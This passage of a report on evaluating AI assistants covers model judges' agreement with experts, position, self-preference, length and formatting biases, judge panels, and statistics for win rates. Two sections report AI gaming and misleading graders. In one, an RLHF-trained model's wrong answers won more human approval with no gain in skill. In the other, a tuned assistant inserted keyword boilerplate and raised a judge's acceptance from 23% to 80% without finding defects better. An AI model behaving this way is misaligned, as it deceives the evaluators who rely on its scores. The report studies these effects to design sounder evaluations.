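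If an unstable verdict counts as a tie worth half a point, Claude's agreement on completions is (278 + 92/2) / 500, or about 65%. The table applies the same calculation to the judges with the highest scores on stable verdicts, and to Claude for comparison.

| Work | Judge | Stable verdicts (of 500) | Agreement on stable verdicts | Agreement with half credit for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 408 | 68.1% | 64.8% |
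| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 181 | 67.4% | 56.3% |
| Chat | Claude Sonnet 4 | 406 | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Edits | Skywork Critic | 285 | 56.1% | 53.5% |
| Edits | Claude Sonnet 4 | 359 | 54.0% | 52.9% |

Atla Selene 1, a model trained for judging, scored highest on stable chat verdicts but reached a stable verdict on barely a third of the pairs. Claude would be more useful in practice. Evaluators should therefore report how often a judge kept its verdict as well as how often it was right.

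Specialised judges had no consistent advantage over general ones. Skywork Critic is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained for judging. In chat, it gave stable verdicts on 417 pairs, compared with 208 for the general version of Llama, but those verdicts matched the developers' preferences less often (61.9% against 66.8%). Its training seems to have made its verdicts more consistent without bringing them closer to the developers' preferences.

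The completions also show why swapping the order of the options is essential. Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the developer had chosen the second option, because developers who chose the first might not have read the second. A judge that always picked the second option would therefore have scored 100% if it had seen each pair only in its original order.

To estimate how well a person could do, Mittal and colleagues had annotators judge 30 examples of each kind. Their majority verdict matched the original developer's on 25 completions, 20 edits and 21 chat replies. With so few examples, the human scores are very uncertain. In chat, the annotators' 70% is hardly better than the best model judge's 67% on stable verdicts.

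TRACE measures how well judges agree with developers' choices, which may not always have been right. A developer can insert a completion that later turns out to contain a bug, and a judge that spotted the bug would have lost a point. The results therefore can't show how well a judge recognises correct code. The judges also had no test results to consult, and the models have since been superseded.

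Some judges also did worse on long inputs. Atla Selene 1 scored 47% overall on completions that fitted within its input limit and 18% on those that the researchers had to cut short. Longer files may be harder to judge even when they fit, but the drop is large enough to justify checking that a whole log fits before asking a model to judge triage notes about it.

### What the judges valued too much

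Mittal and colleagues also estimated which qualities the judges valued more or less than developers did. GPT-4o listed differences between pairs of answers, and three engineers explained their choices on a sample. The researchers combined these into a list of criteria for each kind of work. GPT-5.1 then decided which answer in each pair better met each criterion.

The next step was to find how strongly each criterion predicted a choice. In simplified form, the model they fitted is

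log(p / (1 − p)) = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …

where p is the chance that a grader picks the second answer. Each s is 1 if the second answer meets that criterion better, −1 if the first does, and 0 if they are equal. Each β is the weight of a criterion. The researchers estimated one set of weights from the developers' choices and another from each judge's, then compared them.

As a made-up example, suppose a judge underweights clarity, giving it a weight of 0.3 when developers give it 0.8. If two answers are otherwise equal, being clearer multiplies an answer's odds of winning by about 2.2 (e^0.8) with developers but only about 1.3 (e^0.3) with the judge.

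Eight criteria showed significant differences when the researchers pooled the judges' results. On completions, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code's logic fitted the task and too little to whether it was explicit and clear. In one example, a developer chose code that wrote out the starting case separately, while five of the eight judges with stable verdicts preferred a more compact version. The judges also undervalued clarity in edits. The extra weight on working logic is not necessarily a fault for an evaluator who puts correctness first.

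The chat results matter more for specialised assistants because the judges gave less weight than developers did to domain-specific details, and more to explanations of the code. A model judge may therefore miss some of what makes a specialised assistant useful, or reward whichever system explains more.

These weights show associations and don't prove what caused a verdict. They also depend on GPT-5.1 having scored the criteria correctly. When it scored the pairs a second time, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91, but it could have made the same errors both times.

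### GDPval's automated grader and GDPval-AA

Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader for GDPval. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The five-point gap understates how much less reliable the grader is than an expert, because the experts' own mistakes lower both figures.

Under the same assumptions, an expert picks the better answer about 82% of the time. A grader that picks the better answer with probability g agrees with an expert with probability 0.82g + 0.18(1 − g). For this to equal 66%, g has to be about 75%. The grader is moderately worse than one expert and much worse than a majority of three, which would be right about 92% of the time. If the grader and the experts both favour polished work, the grader could be less accurate than this.

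Zeinali and colleagues report similar agreement for *Joules-to-GDP*. Their judge matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%) when the researchers counted ties as wins. A sample this small is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 55% to 84%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the judge is good enough.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. Each model works in the same harness, with web access and a command line. A language model judges the answers by comparing them with one another, with the models' names hidden. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compared each model's answers with a professional's. The first version of GDPval-AA used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Version 2.1 uses a panel of judges.

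Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. On the usual scale, the chance that system A beats system B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one DeepSeek model at 1600. The 266-point gap means that the judges should prefer Claude's answer about 82% of the time. Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 1857, so Claude should beat it only about 51% of the time, and the margin of error of about 25 points on each rating is larger than their difference.

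Ratings based on a language model's comparisons let a firm rank dozens of models without paying experts for every comparison. They don't show whether any of the work is good enough to use, and a buyer would still need to check whether the judges' preferences match those of its own engineers.

### Research proposals and other work without a test

Model judges do worst on questions whose answers nobody can check soon. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers.

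To get reliable labels, ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers assigned to each group of three proposals. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on preferences only 53% of the time. After it, agreement rose to 68% among judgements that a researcher was strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a clear gap in scores and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

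A chip company could follow the same steps to validate a judge on verification plans. If its engineers agree with each other barely more often than chance, comparing the judge with them won't show whether it is any good. If the evaluator removes the close pairs and keeps only clear, confidently labelled ones, a judge that passes may still do badly on close pairs.

Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, but most other models did not improve consistently with more effort. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Contrary to the rubric, the models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, but this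 is weak evidence because it amounts to only about three more correct pairs.

With 92 pairs, a judge that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. All the other models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within that range.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Both might have judged better with more time and information. The test therefore shows how well models predict fairly quick expert opinions, which may differ from how good the research would turn out to be.

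Judges do better when an answer is either right or wrong. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) ranked models by pairwise comparisons on tasks with known answers and found that the rankings agreed strongly with the models' accuracy. This is consistent with TASTE because a ranking averages over many comparisons, so it can be right even if many single verdicts are wrong, and because a correct answer is easier to recognise than a promising research plan. A company can therefore trust a judge more to assess scripts with known results than to assess advice on which parts of a design to verify first.

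Training a judge on experts' choices may help with the harder cases. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* did this with a small Qwen model. On new pairs of research ideas, the biology version matched scientists' preferences 69% of the time for novelty and 62% for feasibility. The trained judges beat the strongest untrained ones by 14 percentage points on average. Such training needs a large collection of expert preferences, which few companies have for bug triage.

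### When the judge and the assistant are related

Lukassen and colleagues note that earlier research found model judges tend to favour their own answers, but they did not test for this. Removing the systems' names may not prevent it, because a model may rate answers higher when they use the phrasing and structure it tends to produce.

A language model used as a judge may favour the style of a related model. This could happen if a vendor builds a specialised assistant on one of OpenAI's models and the evaluator uses another OpenAI model as the judge. Developers also often train specialised assistants on examples written by a larger model, and the assistant may pick up that model's style. The same bias could then arise if the larger model is the judge. Heavy domain training may weaken the resemblance, but the evaluator can't assume that it does.

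When a judge model often prefers answers from a model in its own family, it may be biased, or those answers may really be better. Telling which requires expert verdicts on the same pairs. Suppose engineers prefer the specialised assistant in 50 of 100 pairs, a judge from the assistant's family prefers it in 62, and an unrelated judge prefers it in 52. The related judge's 12 extra wins suggest favouritism, and the unrelated judge is the safer choice. A buyer who saw only the related judge's verdicts would think the assistant was clearly ahead, even though the engineers were evenly split.

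The judge shouldn't be one of the competitors, although this is hard to avoid when the best judges are also the best general models. In the first GDPval-AA, the judge was a Google model, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places. That ranking makes an overwhelming preference for Google's models unlikely, but a smaller one could still have raised their scores. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis also reported testing the judge for self-preference.

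### Is a panel of judges better?

A panel of models from different companies reduces the influence of any one model family and can cancel random errors. If three judges each pick the better answer 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25).

Shared mistakes reduce this gain. Suppose all three judges are wrong together on 20% of the pairs, perhaps because they share a bias towards one kind of confident explanation. Each judge is right on 93.75% of the remaining pairs, so each is still right on 75% of all pairs. Their majority is then right on only about 79% of all pairs, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that figure above 80%.

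There is good evidence that different judges share weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant changes tended to alter the verdicts of ordinary model judges and typed decision models on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. This may be partly because most of the typed models and one of the ordinary judges came from the Qwen family. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had models choose the next step for research projects. Several models seemed to share some preferences that differed from those of the projects' authors.

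Agreement among the judges on a panel is therefore weak evidence that their verdict is right. The three judges that Zeinali and colleagues compared agreed with one another in 72 to 77% of cases, but we can't tell from that alone how often they were all wrong. A panel of general models may also favour the style of general models over that of a specialised assistant. This could have happened when such a panel graded HealthBench answers for the *Nature Medicine* study.

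A panel is still cheap enough to be worth trying. Having GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash judge 300 short pairs in both orders would cost about $7 at the prices Lukassen and colleagues recorded. Long logs and reports would cost more. The evaluator should check the panel against engineers as carefully as they would check a single judge, and keep it only if it beats its best member on the same sample.

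Panels can also grade work one criterion at a time. In Harvey LAB-AA, a suite of legal tasks, three judges mark each document against a list of criteria. A document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication.

The panel's split votes help decide which verdicts engineers should review. If two judges prefer the specialised assistant's triage note and one flags the counter it names as wrong, an engineer can check the counter in the design. Engineers should also review a random sample of unanimous verdicts, because split votes won't reveal a mistake that all the judges make.

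## When graders reward length or apparent sophistication

Engineers and model judges can both mistakenly prefer an answer because it is long or sounds expert. This bias may help specialised assistants more than general models, since domain training can teach a model the field's vocabulary without teaching it to solve the field's problems. The evidence for this bias is strong in some settings and weak in others, so an evaluator should test for it in the graders who will decide the comparison.

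### Polished answers can mislead experts at first

Developers often train language models by having people rate answers, then making answers like the highly rated ones more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that after such training, a model was no better at its task, but people approved its wrong answers more often. The researchers used standard training and did not ask the model to mislead anyone. Newer models may behave differently, but a vendor that trains its assistant on engineers' ratings could run into the same problem. The buyer's engineers would then be judging answers that the vendor had, in effect, tuned to please people like them.

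Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment on a set of facts. The exam's official jury marked the models' drafts and, according to Karp and colleagues, at first thought they were legally valid. On closer reading, the jury found irrelevant case law, references to provisions that do not exist and, in GPT-4.1's draft, a legal problem that the facts did not contain. All three drafts scored below the 50 points needed to pass.

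Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the drafts, using the exam's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The table compares GPT-4o's marks with the jury's.

| Draft by | Use of the law (of 30): jury | Use of the law: GPT-4o | Language (of 10): jury | Language: GPT-4o | Total (of 100): jury | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
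| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o and the jury almost agreed about the language of the two better drafts but completely disagreed about the law. Polished writing can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also gave 85 to Bielik's draft, which the jury found so brief that it was incomprehensible. GPT-4o seems to have given high scores to anything that resembled a judgment, even though it had the correct analysis. The test used only three drafts and an old model as the judge, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

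The jury corrected its first impression because it read the drafts closely. A grader with two minutes for each answer may never correct a mistaken first impression.

### Security reports at curl

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. Its maintainers have to judge every report of a security flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes an earlier wave of AI-written reports that were confident, polite and false. One described a flaw in a function that did not exist, an invented debugging session and a crash that never happened. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

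Invented reports have been rare since the spring, as Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026). Most reports are now accurate, and many include a working demonstration of the problem. But they are hundreds of lines long, often repetitive, and still unreliable about how serious a problem is.

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the latest figures. On 5 November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and the change it recommended would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

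Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified a vulnerability. This is partly because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as one. Even so, ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. The maintainers couldn't use length to tell the cases apart, because reports on simple problems were as long as those on complex ones.

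The maintainers reached these verdicts by investigating each claim, which Stenberg says takes hours to days. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announced a policy of filing less serious flaws publicly, so that more people can help assess them. Curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks reporters to explain problems briefly and in their own words. An engineer who spends ten minutes comparing each pair of triage notes can't investigate each claim this way, and has to trust many of the severity claims in the notes.

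### Do experts prefer longer answers?

Length was associated with much of the lawyers' preference in *JudgmentBench*, but a larger study, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), found that length had no significant effect. The study analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question, and it controlled for differences in content, in citations and in which models had written the answers. The researchers slightly preferred answers with fewer citations, so a scholarly appearance did not seem to impress them.

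The two results may not conflict. In *JudgmentBench* the better answers were usually longer, which makes length and quality hard to separate. Hou and colleagues estimated a general level of success for each model. If one model always writes at length and wins because of it, they would have attributed some of that advantage to the model instead of to length. Their finding is therefore less reassuring for a buyer whose two systems differ consistently in how much they write.

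On the same comparisons, the model judges Gemma 3 and Qwen3 strongly favoured longer answers, while the specialised judge Skywork Critic showed almost no such preference. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction meant to counter length bias, at least 97% of the verdicts from each of their four judges stayed the same.

### How model judges treat padding

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) separated length from content by having a model expand 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts. Five judges then compared each original with its padded version, and could call a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which a judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one, so 0 means no preference. A similar test compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown formatting, which can include headings, lists and bold type.

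| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama chose the padded answer in 22 more pairs than the original. Claude chose the original in six more pairs than the padded answer, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges may also have favoured the familiar phrasing.

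In another 25 pairs, Soumik compared a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length, and the judges chose the full answer 88 to 100% of the time. All the judges could recognise a more complete answer, but three of them also rewarded words that added nothing.

Formatting had a larger effect than padding on four of the five judges. Two people comparing 30 of the formatting pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Two people is a small sample, but the gap is wide. An assistant that answers with headings and lists could therefore beat an equally good one that writes paragraphs.

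The newest judges seem to penalise length instead of rewarding it. Lukassen and colleagues took 500 pairs of answers and padded the better answer and, separately, the worse one. All five judges from 2026 penalised padding, even though they were instructed to ignore length, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, rewarded it. When the better answer was padded, each of the new judges changed clearly more than 5% of its verdicts, beyond the changes expected by chance. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because both answers in each pair were correct and the better one was mainly clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear.

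A judge that scores one answer at a time may appear almost unaffected by padding. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had GPT-4o mark answers from 1 to 10. Padding lowered its average mark from 9.12 to 8.78, and a factual error lowered it to 4.00. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave much lower marks for factual errors. Gao and colleagues revised the padded answers to keep GPT-4o's marks high, so the true penalty for padding may be larger. A loss of a third of a point hardly matters to a single mark, but it could decide a pairwise comparison between two otherwise equal answers.

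### When style hides weak content

Extra words can also make an answer more persuasive, for instance by stressing how new or important it is. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SciStyleBench, a set of 600 research ideas, each in 15 versions. Some versions change only the style, for example by making an idea sound visionary or overconfident. Others change the substance by removing the supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. Two people checked a sample of the style changes and found that over 92% left the scientific content intact.

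Four general models scored the ideas without being told which versions were sound. On average, they gave the version with stronger content a higher score in 50.4% of pairs. When the stronger version was plainly written and the weaker one was persuasively packaged, the figure was 55.4%. Ji and colleagues count equal scores as failures, so a judge that guesses and often gives equal scores would fall below 50%. Averages near 50% therefore don't necessarily mean the models were guessing. Results also varied widely between models. With no background papers to consult, Qwen3.5-4B scored the plain, stronger idea higher 94% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only 1% of the time.

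Changes in style alone affected the marks for clarity most, which is partly justified, since a verbose text is less clear. One judge, the specialised paper-reviewing model OpenReviewer, barely reacted to style when Ji and colleagues gave it a fixed set of background papers. But it also gave almost everything the same mark, so it never scored a stronger idea above a weaker one. A test of graders therefore needs some pairs with a real difference in content.

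*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar failures in commercial use. An assistant reviewing a contract flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the model judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. Another judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1, because it would have run out of memory and crashed under sustained load. These are selected cases from one set of projects, so they don't show how common the problem is.

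Wahi also reports that the judge favoured explanations containing certain keywords. An automatic process for improving the assistant's instructions picked up this pattern and made the assistant begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those keywords. The judge then accepted 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the assistant found defects no more accurately than before. A vendor that tunes a specialised assistant against a model judge could accidentally produce the same effect, and a buyer who used a similar judge would see a large improvement in scores.

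### Planting pairs with known answers

An evaluator can measure these tendencies by mixing prepared pairs in with the real ones. To make a padded pair, the evaluator takes a sound answer from a practice task and has a model outside the comparison lengthen it without adding anything useful. An engineer then confirms that the meaning is unchanged. The grader should call a tie or slightly prefer the shorter version. If it picks the longer version in 18 of 40 such pairs, picks the shorter in 8 and calls 14 ties, its score for favouring length is (18 − 8) / 40 = +0.25. To check whether the grader simply dislikes length, the evaluator can add a few pairs in which one answer is complete and the other has had a necessary step removed.

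Soumik had to correct an earlier analysis that counted verdicts by each answer's position. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so those counts mixed the effect of position with the effect of length. The evaluator should record both which answer was padded and where it appeared.

In the second kind of test, the evaluator pairs a polished wrong answer with a plain right one. The two notes about the queue that outputs old data are such a pair, and the wrong note scored higher under a weighted rubric. The wrong answers should contain mistakes that would matter to an engineer, ideally ones that assistants made on practice tasks.

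Errors on these pairs don't prove that polish misled the graders, because they might have missed the mistake in a plain answer too. The evaluator therefore needs pairs in which both answers are plain, and pairs in which the right answer is the polished one. This made-up table shows how many errors two kinds of grader might make, with ties counted as errors.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Engineers' errors | Model judge's errors |
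|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 4 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Plain | Polished | 11 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Polished | Plain | 2 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

The engineers make seven extra errors when the wrong answer is polished, so they are drawn to polish. The model judge has the opposite bias and makes seven extra errors when the right answer is polished. An evaluator who polished only the wrong answers would miss this bias and think the judge excellent. Lukassen and colleagues draw the same lesson from their padding test, since only the worse answers were padded in the benchmark they started from.

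The evaluator should spread the versions across graders so that no grader sees two versions of the same task. Graders should have the same time and information for planted pairs as for real ones, and shouldn't know which pairs are planted. The evaluator leaves the planted pairs out of the win rate.

### Adjusting a win rate for length

If the two systems' real answers differ in length, the evaluator can estimate how much of the result goes with that difference. Soumik credits Dubois and colleagues with introducing such a correction in 2024. A simple version for two systems is

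logit P(win) = a + g × d

where P(win) is the chance that a grader picks the specialised assistant's answer, and logit P means log(P / (1 − P)). The length difference d is positive when the specialised assistant's answer is longer. The value g shows how strongly the grader's choices follow length, and a shows the specialised assistant's advantage when both answers are equally long. Standard statistical software can estimate a and g from a list of comparisons that gives the winner and the length difference for each.

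Suppose that d counts the difference in units of 200 words, and that the specialised assistant's answers are on average 180 words longer, so the mean of d is 0.9. Suppose also that the software estimates a = 0.10 and g = 0.8. At the mean difference, the right-hand side is 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, so P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.82), or about 69%. At equal length, d is 0 and P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.10), or about 52%. The specialised assistant's clear lead has almost disappeared. (The raw win rate would be 69% if every pair had the same difference in length, and slightly lower if the differences varied.)

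The evaluator should estimate g separately for engineers and for each model judge. If a judge penalises long answers, g is negative, and the adjustment raises the win rate of the system that writes more.

The estimate is trustworthy only if the data include some pairs of similar length and some in which the system that usually writes less wrote more. If the specialised assistant's answer is always about 180 words longer, many combinations of a and g would fit the results equally well, so the software can't separate a preference for the assistant from a preference for length. One solution is to ask both systems for a short and a long answer to some of the tasks, and have graders compare different pairings of these answers.

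### What if the extra words are useful?

The main objection to length adjustment is that longer answers may deserve to win. A triage note could be 180 words longer because it quotes the log line that proves the cause and gives a command that reproduces the failure. An engineer would be right to prefer it, but the adjustment would take away 17 percentage points that the assistant had earned. The formula accounts only for the number of words, so it treats a useful command the same as a repeated sentence.

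Hou and colleagues addressed part of this problem by adding a measure of how much content each answer had that the other lacked. People preferred answers with more of this unique content, while length had no significant effect. The measure came from a program that compares the meaning of two texts, so it can't establish whether the unique content is correct or useful.

For technical work, the evaluator can use the rubric instead. Suppose the specialised assistant wins 75% of the pairs where its answer meets more rubric items, but only 51% of the pairs where both answers meet the same items. Useful content then probably explains most of its lead. If it wins 70% of the pairs where both meet the same items, and its answers there are much longer, length bias is a more likely explanation, although the rubric may have left something out.

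Evaluators should report the raw and length-adjusted win rates together. If the specialised assistant leads on both, length is unlikely to explain its whole advantage. If it leads only on the raw rate, an engineer should read a sample of its longer winning answers and mark which extra sentences would help someone do the job.

### Choosing a remedy

Telling model judges to ignore length or style is easy, but there is little evidence that it works. Hou and colleagues' instruction changed almost no verdicts. When Ji and colleagues told their judges to consider the influence of style before scoring, the judges' success rate against persuasive packaging rose only from 55.4% to 57.1%. Adding a model trained to point out stylistic features to the judges raised the rate to 89.9%, though few companies would want to train such a model for a single purchase.

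Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score may help more than changing the rubric. In Wahi's tests on 54 collections of code, four rounds of rubric changes brought no lasting improvement, but exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when the judge had to give its reasons first. Most of those reference scores came from a model that Wahi had matched to engineers' scores on 15 of the collections, so the gain in agreement with people is less certain.

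Asking for plain paragraphs within a word limit, as in blinded expert judging, prevents much of the problem and saves grading time. However, a short answer can still be confidently wrong, and a limit that suits a triage summary would cut necessary parts from a verification plan.

Evaluators can adjust for length after the comparisons are complete, without changing the answers. But this doesn't correct for jargon, a confident tone or invented citations. It also doesn't show which answers were right, so a system whose answers are short but wrong could keep its lead after the adjustment.

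Under the correctness-first rule, a wrong answer loses however well it reads. But the rule's value depends on who checks correctness. GPT-4o gave 28 out of 30 points for the use of the law to three drafts that the jury gave zero, so a correctness check by GPT-4o would have passed all three. If the same graders judge both correctness and writing quality, polish can influence both judgements.

Tool checks avoid this bias because a simulator's result doesn't depend on how an answer reads. Under Wahi's rule, a failed mechanical check always overrides a model judge's approval. For scripts and assertions, an evaluator should therefore run the work first, and limit or adjust for length only when comparing answers that pass.

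Grading triage notes takes both direct checks and expert judgment. The evaluator can confirm that the function named in a note exists and that the note's command reproduces the failure. These checks would have quickly exposed the invented bug reports sent to curl. But reproducing a bug doesn't show how serious it is, so an engineer who knows the product has to decide that, with enough time to look beyond the note.

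## Sample size, uncertainty and the final verdict

The tool checks and the engineers' judgements give the evaluator a list of passes, failures and preferences. A different set of tasks would have given a somewhat different list, so part of any model's lead may be due to luck.

A hypothetical company tests a specialised assistant and a general model on 100 bug reports, 100 scripts and 80 verification tasks. For each bug report, three engineers compare the two systems' triage notes. The majority prefers the assistant's note in 60 of the 100 pairs.

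### How precise is a 60% win rate?

The true win rate is the one the company would find if it could test an unlimited number of similar bug reports. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured rate. Over many repeated experiments, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for results that are either 1 or 0:

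p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of independent pairs. The square root is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the result. For 60 wins in 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.049, so the interval is 60% ± 9.6 points, or about 50% to 70%. This means the assistant could be much better or hardly better. If ties count as half a win, this formula makes the interval too wide, and the evaluator should calculate the standard error from the spread of the scores instead.

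A p-value is the chance of a result at least as uneven as the one observed if the two systems were equally good. For a split of 60 to 40, it is 0.057. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, but that threshold is only a convention.

The interval also depends on which tasks the company wants to draw conclusions about. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The company needs to know accuracy on the wider population because it will use the system on future bug reports. The formula above works for this only if the test reports are close to a random sample of the company's work.

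### Deciding how many tasks to run

Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. Researchers often aim for 80%. The table shows how many independent pairs are needed to reach that level, assuming equally good systems would each win half.

| True win rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 782 |

Detecting an advantage half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. With 100 pairs, the company would detect a true win rate of 60% only about half the time. Many published tests are smaller, including the human-rated tests of ChipNeMo, which had 25 to 88 tasks.

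The company should therefore first decide the smallest advantage that would affect its choice. If it would pay for the assistant only when the advantage is large, 50 pairs may be enough. If it can't collect enough pairs to detect the advantage it cares about, it can still run the test, but an inconclusive result will provide little evidence about whether the assistant is better.

### Comparing passes and failures task by task

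The 100 scripts have a pass or fail from the sandbox, and both systems attempted every one.

| | General model passes | General model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant passes | 40 | 18 |
| Assistant fails | 8 | 34 |

The assistant passes 58% of the tasks and the general model 48%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing such a lead with a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one system passes and the other fails. The assistant passes 18 of these 26 tasks and the general model passes the other 8. If the systems were equally good, each of the 26 would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08), so the ten-point lead could plausibly be luck.

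A more lopsided split can give stronger evidence from far fewer tasks. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, where only the first method is right on 8 and only the second is right on 1, for a p-value of 0.04. *PriorProof* (2026) compares a language model with a specialised measure of how new a mathematical proof's technique is. Only the specialised measure was right on 8 pairs of proofs and only the language model was right on 15, for a p-value of 0.21.

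The lead needs an interval too. If b is the number of tasks that only the assistant passes and c the number that only the general model passes, the standard error of the lead is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This is √(26 − 1) / 100, or 5 points, so the interval is 10 ± 9.8, from about 0 to 20 points. If the company had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the interval would have run from −4 to 24. Pairing the scores by task narrows the interval because both systems tend to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones.

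For the same reason, it is a mistake to check only whether the two systems' separate intervals overlap. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), each score was uncertain by 15 to 25 points either way, but the paired test still clearly confirmed one model's 24-point gain.

If the ten-point lead is real and the systems keep differing on 26% of tasks, the company needs about 200 scripts to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping tasks on which two systems are unlikely to differ, since these add cost but no evidence. However, the lead on the remaining tasks will be larger than on the company's ordinary work, so a buyer shouldn't use it to estimate savings.

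### More judgements of the same task

GDPval's 1,980 judgements for each model cover only 220 tasks, and the nine judgements of each task tend to agree. If N is the total number of judgements, m the number per task and r the correlation between judgements of the same task, the equivalent number of independent judgements is

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, the 1,980 judgements are equivalent to 1,980 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 396 independent ones. For a 60% win rate, the interval is then about ±4.8 points, whereas an evaluator who treated all 1,980 as independent would report ±2.2. New tasks would help much more than new graders, who would hardly help at all because even unlimited judgements of each of these 220 tasks would be equivalent to at most 220 / 0.5 = 440 independent ones.

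The company avoids this problem with the 100 bug reports by counting one majority verdict for each report. But the reports may come in groups, for example if 15 describe the same part of the chip. Miller found that on DROP, a test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage.

The bootstrap is an easy remedy. A program draws whole groups at random from the results, with repeats allowed, until it has as many groups as the original test, then calculates the win rate. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the win rates form the confidence interval.

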